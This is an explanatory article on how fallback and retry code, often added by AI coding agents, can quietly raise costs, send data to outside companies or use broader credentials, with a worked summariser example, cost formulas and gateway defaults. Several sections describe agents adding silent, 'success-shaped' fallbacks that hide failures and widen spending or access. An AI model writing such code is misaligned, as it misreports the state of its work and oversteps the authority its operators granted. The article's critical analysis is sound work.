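# Hidden increases in cost and authority in fallback code written by AI agents

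## What are retries, fallbacks, and failing open or closed?

An AI coding agent is a system that edits, runs and tests computer programs over many steps with little human input. The programs that agents write often contain backup paths, which are code that runs when the normal code fails. Many backup paths are harmless, but others call a more expensive service, send data to somebody else's computer, or log in with a credential (a password, key or token) that permits more than the original one did. The program still returns a result that looks normal. The question is whether a backup path added by an agent uses more expensive, more remote or more privileged resources than the code it replaces. The terms for describing backup paths, such as "retry" and "fallback", are older than coding agents, and programmers use them loosely.

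### Coding agents and pull requests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes coding agents, which take on a whole task such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, from earlier AI programming tools, which completed a line or a block of code while a person typed. A coding agent runs a large language model in a loop. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes how the model calls tools to read and write files, run commands and run tests, then continues from the results until it reaches its goal or meets a stopping condition. Well-known coding agents include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot.

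Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, advises users to supply a check that passes or fails, such as a set of tests. The agent then works, runs the check, reads the result and tries again until the check passes. Without a check, it stops when the work looks done. A program that has quietly switched to its backup path can look done and can also pass many tests, so the agent may stop in either case.

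Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch of a project (a separate line of work on the same code) into another. The pull request shows the author's description, the results of automated checks and the changes line by line. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises the code, and someone merges it.

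*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents, gives an example of an agent following this routine. Copilot received an issue (a written report of a bug or a request), wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer gave feedback, and the agent made a further change and replied. People often add their own code along the way, so the label "agent-written" is rarely exact. *Testing with Coding Agents* uses the term "agent-supported" pull requests and identifies them by the traces agents leave, so it probably counts some agents' work as human.

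### Four ways to respond to a failure

The primary path is the code that runs when nothing has gone wrong. Even if it is well written, it can fail when a network connection drops, a server is overloaded, or a password expires. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts the possible responses to such failures into four kinds.

- A retry performs the failed operation again, either at once or after a delay. Someone who hears a busy tone and redials is retrying.
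- A proactive retry performs the operation several times in parallel and uses whichever attempt finishes first. Two friends who want concert tickets might ring the same booking line from two phones and go ahead with the call that gets through.
- Failover performs the operation against a different copy of the same service. A customer who finds one cash machine out of order and walks to the next one along has failed over.
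- A fallback uses a different mechanism to achieve the same result. Gabrielson's example is an airport whose display boards go dark, so that staff write the flights on whiteboards. Passengers can still find their gates, but the whiteboards are hard to read and hard to keep current, and the staff may copy something down wrong.

Retries and failover repeat the operation the programmer chose, so a success means the same thing on a later attempt as on the first. A fallback substitutes a different operation, whose result may have the same format as the original but differ in accuracy, price, or who saw the data. Most problems with hidden cost and authority therefore come from fallbacks, though retries can also add cost.

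The boundary between failover and fallback is less clear than the definitions suggest. A program might use a language model to sort incoming email. If the first server doesn't respond and the program switches to a second server where the same provider runs the same model on the same terms, that is failover. Switching to another company's model is better described as a fallback, because the answers, the price and the handling of private mail can all change. Programmers use either word for either case, so a reviewer learns little from the label and has to check what the code calls.

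Gabrielson calls a second mechanism failover rather than fallback if the service runs both mechanisms all the time and treats both as equally valid sources of data. He writes that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in its own services and prefers code that runs every day. He also warns that retries can turn into something like a fallback, because a service may go months without needing many and then make a great many in conditions that nobody has tested. Proactive retries avoid this problem because the service sends the extra requests whether or not anything has failed.

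Programs can also have an ordered list of backup paths, called a fallback chain, and try each one when the one before it fails. An escalation is a step along the chain to something that costs more, is further away or has more authority. The definition of a fallback allows escalation.

### Exceptions and try/catch

A program has to detect a failure before it can respond to it. Most modern programming languages do this with exceptions. When a piece of code can't finish its job, it stops and raises an exception, a signal with a description of the problem. The signal passes to the code that ran the failed piece, then to the code that ran that, and so on until it reaches code written to handle it. If no such code exists, the program usually stops and prints an error message.

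Code that deals with an exception is said to catch it. The usual construct has two parts, a "try" block that holds the risky operation and a "catch" block that holds the response. (Python spells the second word `except`, and Ruby spells it `rescue`.) Here is a short invented example:

```
try {
  summary = summariseOnThisComputer(report)
} catch (error) {
  summary = summariseWithPaidService(report)
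}
show(summary)
```

The computer first runs the second line, which summarises a report using free software on the user's own machine. If that works, the computer skips the catch block. If it raises an exception, the computer runs the fourth line, which sends the report over the internet to a company that charges for every request. In both cases, the last line then puts a summary on the screen.

The variable `error` in the third line describes what went wrong, but the fragment never uses it. This is a silent fallback, because no message reaches the user, the code that requested the summary, or the operator. If the local software failed because somebody moved a file, every later report will also go to the paid service while the file is missing, and the screen will look the same.

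A catch block can cause this sort of confusion without calling another service. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a function that reads a number from a database and returns 0 if the database can't be reached. The function logs a warning, but the calling code can't distinguish a real zero from a broken connection. This matters a great deal if the number is the price of an item in a shop.

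A narrow block catches one named problem, such as a request timing out, and lets everything else through. A broad block catches every exception, including those caused by the programmer's own mistakes. In the fragment above, a misspelt name inside the local summariser could send reports to the paid service, just as a real breakdown would. A block can also record the exception and raise it again, which leaves the calling code to decide what to do.

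### How an agent comes to add error handling

People who ask agents for features or repairs seldom say what should happen on failure, so the agent often decides. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Sean Goedecke describes asking Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. A suitable technique is the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network of links. He reports that agents given this sort of job usually build the clustering and then add a simpler method in case it fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. A developer who isn't careful may not know which method produced the groups on the screen. Goedecke also lists other fallbacks, such as a fixed reply for when a request to an AI model fails and placeholder data for when part of an outside source doesn't load.

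Agents can also add retries and fallbacks during repairs, when a user pastes in an error message without saying what the program should do. *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* (2026) lists wrapping the failing function in a try/catch block or a retry among the habits of agents. This removes the error message but may leave its cause in place.

In *Early error handling gives away an agent built the feature*, a developer who has reviewed thousands of agents' changes describes agents adding rescue blocks and fallbacks before anyone has seen which errors the software produces. He gets the core of a feature working first, then handles the failures he has seen. Automated review can also lead to unnecessary error handling. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code guide that a reviewing agent told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on every finding produces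 defensive code for cases that can't happen.

Unrequested error handling is not wrong in itself. *AppForge* (2025), which had language models build Android apps, includes code by OpenAI's GPT-5 that goes beyond the basic requirements. If a phone lacks the expected settings screen, one fallback in that code opens the app's details page in the phone's settings instead. This costs nothing and sends no data anywhere, and many users would welcome it.

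*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how coding agents treat risk, offers a usable standard for "unnecessary" based on what the evidence in the task establishes. A guard is unnecessary if the project's files show that the failure can't arise, as with a guard against simultaneous calls in a program that never makes two calls at once. Without that fact, the same guard may be reasonable. So you often can't tell from the code alone whether a fallback belongs in it.

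Anthropic and OpenAI have published instructions to curb their agents' habit of adding fallbacks. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that two of its older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, tend to overengineer, and offers a sample instruction not to add fallbacks "for scenarios that can't happen." OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, also for an older model, recommends a prompt that forbids broad try/catch blocks and "success-shaped fallbacks", which are backup paths whose results pass for the real thing. The same prompt tells the agent to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and to finish a working version. These instructions show what the companies want from their models, but they are little evidence of how often the models comply.

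### Degrading gracefully and failing fast

Graceful degradation means that a system keeps working, at reduced quality or with fewer functions, after part of it has failed. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* gives the standard example, a shop's website (a hard dependency is a component that a program can't work without). The landing page uses separate systems for recommendations, popular products, and the customer's orders. If the recommendations fail, the page shows everything else, and the customer can still buy things.

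Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* uses the term more narrowly, for systems under heavy load. When traffic peaks, Google Search favours results from higher-ranked pages, which may reduce accuracy, then recomputes the results when the load drops. The wider AWS sense fits coding agents better because the failures their code handles are often missing files, bad credentials or unresponsive services.

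Graceful degradation is an outcome, and a fallback is one means of achieving it, though people tend to treat them as the same thing. The airport's whiteboards are an example of both. The paid summariser in the code fragment is a fallback with no degradation that the user can see, and its summaries might well be better than the free ones. Users complain when quality falls, but they have no reason to complain when a program starts spending more on their behalf and the results improve.

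Failing fast is the opposite policy, in which a system reports a problem as soon as it detects one and usually stops, so that it doesn't continue a process that may already be flawed. For example, a program might check at startup that it has its database password, and exit if the password is missing. The operator then gets an error that states the cause. A program without this check would start normally and fail hours later, with an error that seemed unrelated to the password. Removing the catch block from the summariser would make it fail fast. The user would see an error instead of a summary, and the report would stay on the machine.

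### Failing open and failing closed

Some parts of a program, such as login checks, spending limits and virus scans, control whether an operation may proceed. When one of these controls breaks, the program can either fail open, which means allowing the operation, or fail closed, which means refusing it.

Electric door locks involve the same choice in a power cut. Some need current to stay locked, so they release when the power goes out, while others need current to unlock, so they stay locked. An office's fire exit should have the type that releases, because people may have to get out of a burning building. A store room full of medical records should have the type that stays locked, because otherwise a thief could get in by cutting the power. The right type depends on whether the priority is to protect the people inside or the contents of the room. If someone might be working in the record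 room, the door also needs a mechanical handle on the inside, so that they can get out while it stays locked from the outside.

This makes the term "fail-safe" ambiguous. It means that a failure will do minimal harm, but it doesn't specify whose harm counts. On railways, the answer is simple enough to build into the hardware. When the cable of a semaphore signal breaks, the arm returns to "danger" and the trains stop. Software controls seldom have such an obvious safe state, so whoever writes them has to choose one.

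Security guidance favours failing closed where money or access is involved. The nonprofit OWASP publishes a widely used list of security risks in web software, and the 2025 edition has a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" (MITRE, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*). *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten*, from the training company Secure Code Warrior, relays an example about a financial transaction with several steps. If an error occurs partway through, the system should undo the whole transaction and start again, because trying to continue from the middle can create mistakes that nobody can repair, or let an attacker drain the account. By contrast, AWS advises that a program should often keep working when it fails to send routine performance figures to a monitoring service, though a long gap in monitoring data is often unacceptable too.

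In code, the choice between failing open and failing closed can come down to one word. Suppose the summariser has to check with a separate budget service that money is left before each paid request. If the budget service is down, the check raises an exception. The code fails open if the catch block returns "yes" and fails closed if it returns "no". An agent told only to stop the crash could write either, and both would stop it. With "yes", the summariser keeps sending reports to the paid service with no working limit on spending.

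## When does a backup path count as an escalation?

A backup path usually has a drawback, or the programmer would have made it the primary path. Gabrielson's article for AWS gives the example of a program that requests memory one way and, if that fails, tries another. If the second way is more likely to work, there must be some reason not to use it every time, and he suggests that it might be slower. Many fallbacks produce a worse result, but some produce one that is as good or better, and the drawback is what the program used to get it.

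Moving to a backup path is an escalation if the new path ranks higher than the previous one on price, location or authority, even if it ranks lower on the others. For example, a backup that sends a client's confidential file to another company is an escalation even if the call costs a cent less.

### The three scales

Price means the cost of one call for the same input. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for the text a model reads and a higher rate for the text it writes. These rates can vary for the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a large model, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and twice those rates for a faster mode. A program that responds to a timeout by resending the request in the faster mode has escalated,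 even though the code names the same model both times.

Location describes how far the data travels. The nearest level is the same process, meaning inside the running program. The next levels are, in order, another program on the same machine, another machine on the organisation's network, and an outside company's computers. In about 2001, Amazon's retail website had a fallback that moved up this scale, though only from one machine to another inside the company. Each web server kept products' shipping speeds in a cache, a local store of recently used data, and queried a central database if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the whole website went down. Amazon's warehouses worldwide relied on the same database, so they stopped too.

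The four levels are coarse, because two outside services can treat the same document differently. By default, Anthropic keeps data sent to its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though eligible customers can arrange for no data to be kept. Under the default, falling back to Fable from a hosted service that stores nothing would leave a copy of the document with Anthropic, even though both services are outside the firm.

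Authority is what a credential permits the code to read, change or spend, whether or not the code uses that permission. Sometimes two credentials can't be ranked, because each permits something the other doesn't. Switching to the backup path still counts as an escalation in that case, because the backup path has a permission that the primary path lacked.

Permission to spend can be easy to overlook. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes a setting in a gateway, a program that passes requests to models from many companies. An operator can give a key a spending cap for each model, and the gateway normally refuses requests for a model once the key reaches that model's cap. With the setting on, the gateway instead sends the request to the next model on a list that still has budget left. The caps still apply, but requests made with the key can use up each model's budget in turn, and nobody gets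 the refusal that would have shown the first budget had run out.

A fallback can reduce cost while increasing authority. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, includes a 10% surcharge for regional processing on recent models, and Anthropic adds the same amount for running a request only in the United States. If a program switches from a regional service to the provider's global one when the regional one fails, each call becomes about 9% cheaper, but the document may now leave the region, which monitoring cost alone would not reveal.

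Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for Android developers, describes settings that let an app fall back in either direction between a model on the phone and one in Google's cloud. With `PREFER_ON_DEVICE`, the app uses the phone's model, which costs nothing per request, and switches to the cloud if that model is unavailable or can't handle the request. The fallback is an escalation because the request then costs money and leaves the phone. With `PREFER_IN_CLOUD`, the app switches to the phone's model when the phone is offline, so the request is free and stays on the phone. With `ONLY_ON_DEVICE`, the app never switches and raises an exception instead.

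Firebase (2025), the Google platform that supplies this feature, suggests a similar web app that summarises personal notes and emails on the user's device, with the cloud as an automatic backup. Its post describes the app switching to the cloud when the device is offline, which is presumably a mistake, since an offline device couldn't reach the cloud. The choice between "prefer" and "only" determines whether the user's emails can leave the device.

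### A summariser with three paths

Imagine a firm that summarises documents with a model on its own server. The server sometimes fails, so the firm asks a coding agent to make the summariser more reliable, and the agent adds two backup paths. Both use hosted models, which run on the vendor's computers.

```
function summarise(document) {
  try {
    return ask(FIRM_SERVER, document, SERVER_KEY)
  } catch (error) { }

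  try {
    return ask(SMALL_HOSTED_MODEL, document, SUMMARISER_KEY)
  } catch (error) { }

  return ask(LARGE_HOSTED_MODEL, document, ORGANISATION_KEY)
}
```

Each `catch` block is empty, so the program discards the error and moves on to the next model. `SERVER_KEY` works only on the firm's server. `SUMMARISER_KEY` lets the program buy answers from the small hosted model, up to a monthly limit. `ORGANISATION_KEY` lets it use everything the firm buys from the provider and read files that other teams have stored there.

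| Path | Price per request | Location | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the firm's server | 0.1 cents | Own network | Use of one server |
| Small hosted model | 1 cent (higher) | Outside company (higher) | Limited spending on one model (higher) |
| Large hosted model | 10 cents (higher) | Same outside company (unchanged) | All the firm's spending and files with the provider (higher) |

The step from the firm's server to the small hosted model rises on all three scales, though the rise in authority is slight. The step from the small hosted model to the large one leaves location unchanged, multiplies the price by ten and adds a great deal of authority that the summariser doesn't need. A key limited to the large model would have worked just as well. (Some programs try a whole list of identities until one is accepted, which is known as a credential chain.)

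If a different company ran the large model, two outside companies might end up with the document, because the small model's provider may have received it before its model failed.

### The expected cost of a request

Let c1, c2 and c3 be the prices of the firm's server, the small hosted model and the large hosted model. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that the firm's server and the small hosted model fail. The average cost of a request is then:

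E = c1 + p1·c2 + p1·p2·c3

Every request goes to the firm's server, so each costs at least c1. A fraction p1 goes on to the small hosted model, and a fraction p1·p2 reaches the large one. The large model's failure rate isn't in the formula because no further path follows it.

With the prices in the table and failure rates of 2% and 5%, E is 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.13 cents. Only one request in a thousand reaches the large model, and the two backup paths together add 0.03 cents to the average.

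During an outage, the summaries keep arriving but the average cost rises sharply. If the firm's server is down, p1 becomes 1 and the average rises to 1.6 cents, about 12 times the usual cost. If the small hosted model is down as well, every request costs 11.1 cents, about 85 times the usual cost. For a firm that summarises 10,000 documents a day, an ordinary day costs $13, a day without its own server costs $160, and a day without either of the cheaper models costs $1,110.

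A tenfold step in price is modest by current standards. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the page for the company's small model, lists $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, so Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much. For prompts over 100,000 tokens, Haiku's rates are five times higher and the gap shrinks to 16 times. OpenAI has listed GPT-6 Luna at the same rates as Haiku, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna. Other steps are smaller, with GPT-6.2 Astra costing four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra ten times as much as GPT-6.1 Terra.

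Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a large page of documentation comes to about 25,000 tokens. At these prices, if the summary is 1,000 tokens long and both models divide text into tokens the same way, the job costs 0.3 cents with Haiku 5.5 and 24 cents with Fable 5.2. With the firm's server still at 0.1 cents and the same failure rates, the formula gives the same averages as before, 0.13 cents ordinarily and 1.6 cents when the firm's server is down. When both cheaper models are down, the average is 24.4 cents, nearly 190 times the ordinary figure. So a firm can't estimate its worst case from its ordinary bills, or even from its bills during a smaller outage.

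The formula assumes that the firm pays for every attempt, including those that fail. Providers' rules on this vary:

- Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service* warns that customers pay for a request that times out if the service did any processing.
- Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers requests that a safety filter declines. If the refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it in some categories, such as biology, but not in others, such as cybersecurity. If the refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the output so far.

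A failed call to the firm's own server probably adds nothing to the bill, since the firm runs the server anyway. Treating every failed attempt as free would change the three averages only a little, from 0.13, 1.6 and 11.1 cents to about 0.127, 1.45 and 10 cents.

The other assumption, that failures are independent, is harder to defend. It means that the small hosted model is no more likely to fail when the firm's server has just failed. But Amazon's caches failed together, and a damaged document could make any model that tried to read it fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which examined incidents at Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in language-model services. In a chain with several hosted models, two from the same provider could therefore plausibly go down together at times. If the small hosted model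 failed half the time when the firm's server had failed, the average cost would be 0.22 cents, and ten times as many requests would reach the large model.

Long documents complicate the estimate further because they cost more to process and may exceed the amount of text a small model can read. LangChain, which makes tools for building programs on language models, suggests falling back to another model in that case. The documents that reach the large model may therefore be the most expensive ones.

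### Why the change stays hidden

All three paths return text that doesn't identify the model that wrote it. The same is true of LangChain's sample code, which joins two sequences of steps with `badChain.withFallbacks([goodChain])` and prints the answer the same way whichever sequence produced it.

Programs often receive this information and discard it. Anthropic has a fallback service for requests that its safety filters decline. The response includes the name of the model that answered, marks the point where one model took over from another, and lists every attempt with its token counts. If a summariser keeps only the text, its users won't see any of this.

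Tests seldom reach the backup paths either. When the firm's server is working, the first `return` ends the function before the backup code runs. A developer can simulate a failure, but Gabrielson warns that a simulated failure may not reproduce the conditions of a real one. Simulating one failed cache wouldn't have revealed Amazon's problem, which occurred only when caches failed on many machines. He adds that a fallback may not run until years after it was written, when the engineers will probably have forgotten how it works. Even a test that reaches the large hosted model will probably pass, because the test checks the summary and the large model writes good summaries.

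*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, describes code that compiles, passes its tests and returns a value, but continues running in a degraded state after a failure. One form is "graceful degradation without disclosure". The summariser's fallback is also undisclosed, but its output may not degrade at all, so a reviewer who looks for poor quality could miss the problem.

The remaining evidence is in the bill and the access log, and in many organisations the people who read those didn't write or review the code. They may not know which model the summariser was supposed to use. Bills can also combine charges. Customers who buy Claude through Anthropic's own platform on AWS see a single line for all usage on their AWS bill, with the breakdown in a separate console. A rise from $13 to $160 a day would stand out at a small firm but could easily go unnoticed at a company that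 spends thousands of dollars a day on models.

LiteLLM's gateway records the cost of a rerouted request under the backup model, so someone watching the original model's budget would see spending stop at the cap, as intended. An organisation-wide key causes a similar problem in access logs. Many programs may share the key, so an entry that identifies only the key won't show which program used it.

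### Invented data, planned cascades and plain retries

A fallback to worse or invented data has nearly the opposite fault to an escalation, because it usually costs very little but gives a wrong or poor answer. Most of the agent-written fallbacks Goedecke describes are of this type, such as a basic keyword check in place of a sophisticated spam detector. If the summariser returned a stock sentence whenever the firm's server failed, it wouldn't cost more, send the document anywhere else or need a new credential, but it would mislead the reader.

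The two faults need different checks. Comparing the program's output with a known good answer will catch a stock sentence, but not a switch to a more expensive model that writes a good summary. A reviewer can catch that switch by listing the services and credentials the code can use, though the list won't reveal a stock sentence. Fixing one fault can introduce the other. If a developer forbids placeholder text, an agent could comply by calling the large hosted model, which returns a real summary. Some fallbacks have both faults, such as switching from a good in-house model to a worse one run by another company.

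Researchers also use the word "escalate" for a planned switch from a cheap model to an expensive one. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a cascade in which a program sends each question to a small model, judges the quality of the answer, and either accepts it or escalates the question to a larger model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. The larger model in a cascade isn't a backup path, because it runs as part of normal operation and its cost is planned.

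*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the average cost of a two-model cascade as the price of the cheap model plus (1 − a) times the price of the expensive one, where a is the share of the cheap model's answers that a checker accepts. If the cheap model costs 1 cent per call and the expensive one costs 10 cents, the cascade is cheaper than always calling the expensive model if the checker accepts more than a tenth of the cheap model's answers.

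A cascade can also improve quality. In an example from the same paper, one model is right half the time, and a perfect checker sends only its wrong answers to the next model. If that model gets half of those right, the cascade is right 75% of the time. The summariser has no such checker. It tries the next model only when a call fails, so it accepts a poor summary from any model that responds. A cascade can become a hidden expense too. If its checker broke and rejected everything, every question would cost 11 cents, and the answers would still look normal.

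A plain retry uses the same service and credential, so it doesn't move up any of the three scales, although the extra attempts can add to the bill, especially if several layers of a system each retry (retry amplification). In the summariser, one retry on the firm's server would lower the average cost. If the retry also had an independent 2% chance of failing, only 4 requests in 10,000 would reach the small hosted model, and the average would fall from 0.13 to about 0.103 cents. During a long outage, the retry would fail too and, by the same accounting, add 0.1 cents to each request.

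## How do retries and fallbacks raise costs and move work to remote services?

A retry repeats a call at the same price, so the added cost depends on the number of calls. That number is easy to work out for a single function but harder when several layers of a program each retry on their own, because one failure at the bottom can set off retries in the layers above it.

### How one request becomes many

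Suppose a function calls a paid service, each attempt fails with probability p, and the function retries up to n times before giving up. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability p. The third happens only if the first two fail, which has probability p², and so on up to the last permitted retry. The average number of attempts is therefore:

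1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ = (1 − p^(n+1)) / (1 − p)

Multiplying the sum by 1 − p cancels everything except the first and last terms, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives the right-hand side. If half of all attempts fail and the function allows three retries, it makes an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 1.875, attempts per call.

Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, call this average the retry amplification factor and extend it to microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network to do a larger job. If d layers all retry in the same way, the load on the bottom service can grow by up to:

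((1 − p^(n+1)) / (1 − p))^d

Three layers with the same settings as before give 1.875³, or 6.59 calls for each original request.

The formula applies the same failure rate to every layer, so 6.59 describes a system where half of all calls fail at every level. If only the bottom service is faulty, the layer directly above it gives up only when four attempts in a row fail. This happens one time in 16, so the higher layers seldom need to retry. The bottom service then receives about 2 calls per request on average, and adding more layers barely changes that. Mehan and Saluja's introduction says that two layers retrying against a service that fails half its requests produce about nine times the normal load, but their formula gives at most 3.5 times.

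In a complete outage, every layer makes all four of its attempts, so three layers turn one request into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls, all of which fail.

Programs that use language models can easily have three layers of retries. The library that sends the requests may retry automatically, and so may a gateway between the program and the provider. A coding agent that wraps the call in a retry loop adds a third layer, and the file it is editing may not show the other two.

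### When the provider charges for every attempt

If the provider charges for failed attempts, the amplification factor also multiplies the bill. If one layer retries and half of all attempts fail, a 10-cent call costs 18.75 cents on average. If three layers retry during a complete outage, the same call costs $6.40.

Retries don't raise the average cost of a successful answer if failures are independent. If each call costs 10 cents and fails half the time, each success costs 20 cents on average without retries. With up to three retries, the average request costs 18.75 cents and 15 out of 16 requests succeed, which is also 20 cents per success. In general, the average cost of a success is the price of an attempt divided by 1 − p, where p is the chance that an attempt fails, whatever the number of retries. Retrying after brief, unrelated failures is therefore usually worth the money, but retrying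 wastes money when the cause of the failure persists, as with an expired password or a document that the model can't read.

Timeouts are a particular risk with providers that can charge for them, such as Azure. If a program waits 30 seconds for an answer that takes 40, then retries three times with the same limit, it could pay for four answers and receive none. A longer limit would have let the first request finish, at a quarter of the cost.

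### Retry settings in 200 projects

Mehan and Saluja also examined how programmers configure retries. They searched GitHub for actively developed projects involving microservices or distributed systems, with more than 50 stars (users' bookmarks), and analysed the first 200 on their list, all written mainly in Python. Using text patterns, they found 162 apparent retry settings. They discarded 41 from documentation, examples and tests, and 8 duplicates, leaving 113 production configurations from 23 projects.

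Many of these settings would add load to a service that is already struggling. In 35 of the 113 configurations (31.0%), the program retried without any delay. Only 73 stated a maximum number of retries, and 32 of those allowed more than five, although the large cloud providers recommend about three attempts. None of the 23 projects coordinated retries between services, so when one service calls another, their retries could multiply the number of calls.

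Only one configuration randomised its delay. Without randomisation, a thousand programs that fail together and each wait exactly one second will all retry together. Randomising the delay usually takes one line of code.

One project supplied 23 of the 113 configurations and three projects supplied 44%, so these percentages partly reflect the habits of a few teams.

The researchers also checked for retries that their patterns had missed. They took a random sample of 30 from the 177 projects with no detected retries and searched each in full. Ten of them did retry calls to another service, mostly in hand-written loops. The patterns had found retries in only 11.5% of the 200 projects, but if the sample is typical, about 41% use them, with a plausible range of 28.5% to 56.8%.

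Mehan and Saluja say the patterns missed a third of the projects that retry, but the share was probably about seven in ten, because a third of 177 is 59 missed projects, compared with 23 found. The 113 configurations therefore come from the code that was easiest to recognise, and the hand-written loops could be better or worse than these.

The study doesn't separate code written by people from code written by agents, so it can't show whether agents configure retries badly. It does show that poor retry settings are common in popular software.

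### Retries that made things worse

In the second half of the study, Mehan and Saluja simulated a chain of five services modelled on an online shop. Each service could handle 1,000 requests a second and normally received 500. The standard policy retried up to three times, after waits of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds with some random variation. This is better practice than most of the code in their sample. They ran each policy 100 times under three kinds of fault.

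| Fault | Predicted load | Measured load | Success without retries | Success with standard retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service fails half its requests | 1.88 times normal | 1.18 times | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| Failures at two services climb from 10% to 70% | Up to 6.42 times | 1.19 times | 65.4% | 55.1% |
| Three services each fail 60% of requests | 10.30 times | 1.34 times | 55.4% | 41.5% |

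Standard retries did worse than no retries under all three faults. Mehan and Saluja give several reasons. A retry takes a place in the queue that a new request could have used. Each failed attempt also uses processing time, so other callers wait longer and some give up. When most requests are failing, many retries have little chance of success.

The measured load was far below the predicted load. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the formula's assumption that queues have unlimited length. A simulated service rejects requests once its queue is full, which limits the amplification. The waits between retries also spread the extra calls over time, and the runs ended before the load could reach the steady state that the formula describes. Used as a forecast, the formula would have overestimated the load under the worst fault by a factor of nearly eight.

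Some of the simulation's figures are hard to reconcile. A load of 1.34 times normal is 670 requests a second, well below each service's capacity of 1,000, so it isn't clear why the queues filled. Perhaps the retries came in bursts, or the figure is an average over services. If three services in a row each failed 60% of requests throughout a run, only about 6% would get through, so the faults presumably lasted for only part of each run. The simulation supports the claim that ordinary retries can make an overload worse, but the drop from 55.4% to 41.5% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real system.

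### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal traffic. Once the program has used up that share, it returns further failures to the caller without retrying. A circuit breaker blocks all calls to a failing service for a while when the failure rate passes a threshold.

Mehan and Saluja tested a circuit breaker that opened when half of the calls failed and stayed open for 30 seconds. They also tested a retry budget of their own design, which starts at 20% of normal load and halves every second while more than 30% of requests are failing or the service signals that it is overloaded. The budget recovers when the failure rate drops below 5%.

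Both kept the load within 3% of normal. With the adaptive budget, success rates were within one percentage point of those with no retries. The circuit breaker did about as well, and the researchers acknowledge that it is simpler to build. Neither did better than making no retries under these faults, although a budget leaves room to recover from a brief failure. The researchers didn't measure the fixed budgets in Envoy and Linkerd, two established tools for managing traffic between services, though they call these budgets the most practical option at present.

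Even a crude retry budget helps control costs. If each of three layers may add at most 20% to its calls, a complete outage multiplies total calls by 1.2³, or about 1.7, compared with 64 without budgets.

A circuit breaker can raise the bill when the program's backup path is more expensive. If the firm's server in the summariser example failed half its requests, about half of the documents would go to the hosted model. A breaker that then opened would send every document there for 30 seconds at a time, including those the firm's own server could have handled.

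### Gateways that switch to their own keys

Some fallbacks change who pays the provider, and the program may contain no instruction to do so. AI gateway companies often sell access to models through their own accounts with the providers. Many also let customers supply keys from their own accounts, perhaps to use free credits or a negotiated discount. If a customer's key fails, the gateway can return an error or resend the request with its own key and charge the customer.

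By default, the hosting company Vercel's AI Gateway retries a failed request with Vercel's keys and charges the customer's prepaid credits, according to *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK) to AI Gateway*. Vercel's tutorial *How Do I Bring My Own Provider Keys?* shows the record of one such request. Both attempts went to Anthropic. The first used the customer's key and failed as unauthorised, and the second used Vercel's key and succeeded. The program received its answer, and the only visible difference was a field in the response that named the type of credential.

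An "unauthorised" error can mean that somebody has revoked the key. If a manager revokes a key at Anthropic because a program is spending too much, the program might therefore carry on with Vercel's key. Vercel also documents that if a customer doing routine maintenance deletes a key from the gateway and then adds a new one, any requests in between use Vercel's keys. A customer can store up to ten keys for each provider, but when the one in use fails, the gateway switches to Vercel's key without trying the others.

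Customers can turn this fallback off, but Vercel then charges $0.20 for every 1,000 requests that use their own keys, a fee it doesn't charge when the fallback is on. That is 0.02 cents per request, or about 7% of the cost of summarising a long page with Haiku 5.5 and a negligible share of the cost with Fable 5.2. The fee is a modest price for knowing which account will pay, but both it and the default setting encourage customers to keep the fallback on.

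Turning off this fallback doesn't disable the others. The gateway still tries any keys the customer has for other providers of the same model, and then the next model on the customer's list. The fee also applies to requests to private models that customers connect. To avoid it, Vercel suggests turning the fallback back on and giving private-model requests a backup that Vercel provides. Following that advice would save a fiftieth of a cent per request, but it would also send private-model requests to that backup whenever the private model failed.

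Other gateways have similar defaults. OpenRouter switches to its shared connections to providers, and spends the customer's OpenRouter credits, when all of the customer's keys have failed or reached their rate limits. It does the same when a program requests a model that the customer's key isn't set up to cover, so limiting a key to cheap models doesn't, by default, prevent a program from using an expensive one. A setting on each key can prevent the switch. Ramp's *Bring your own key* describes a gateway that by default retries the same model with a shared key after an authentication error, a rate limit or an outage.

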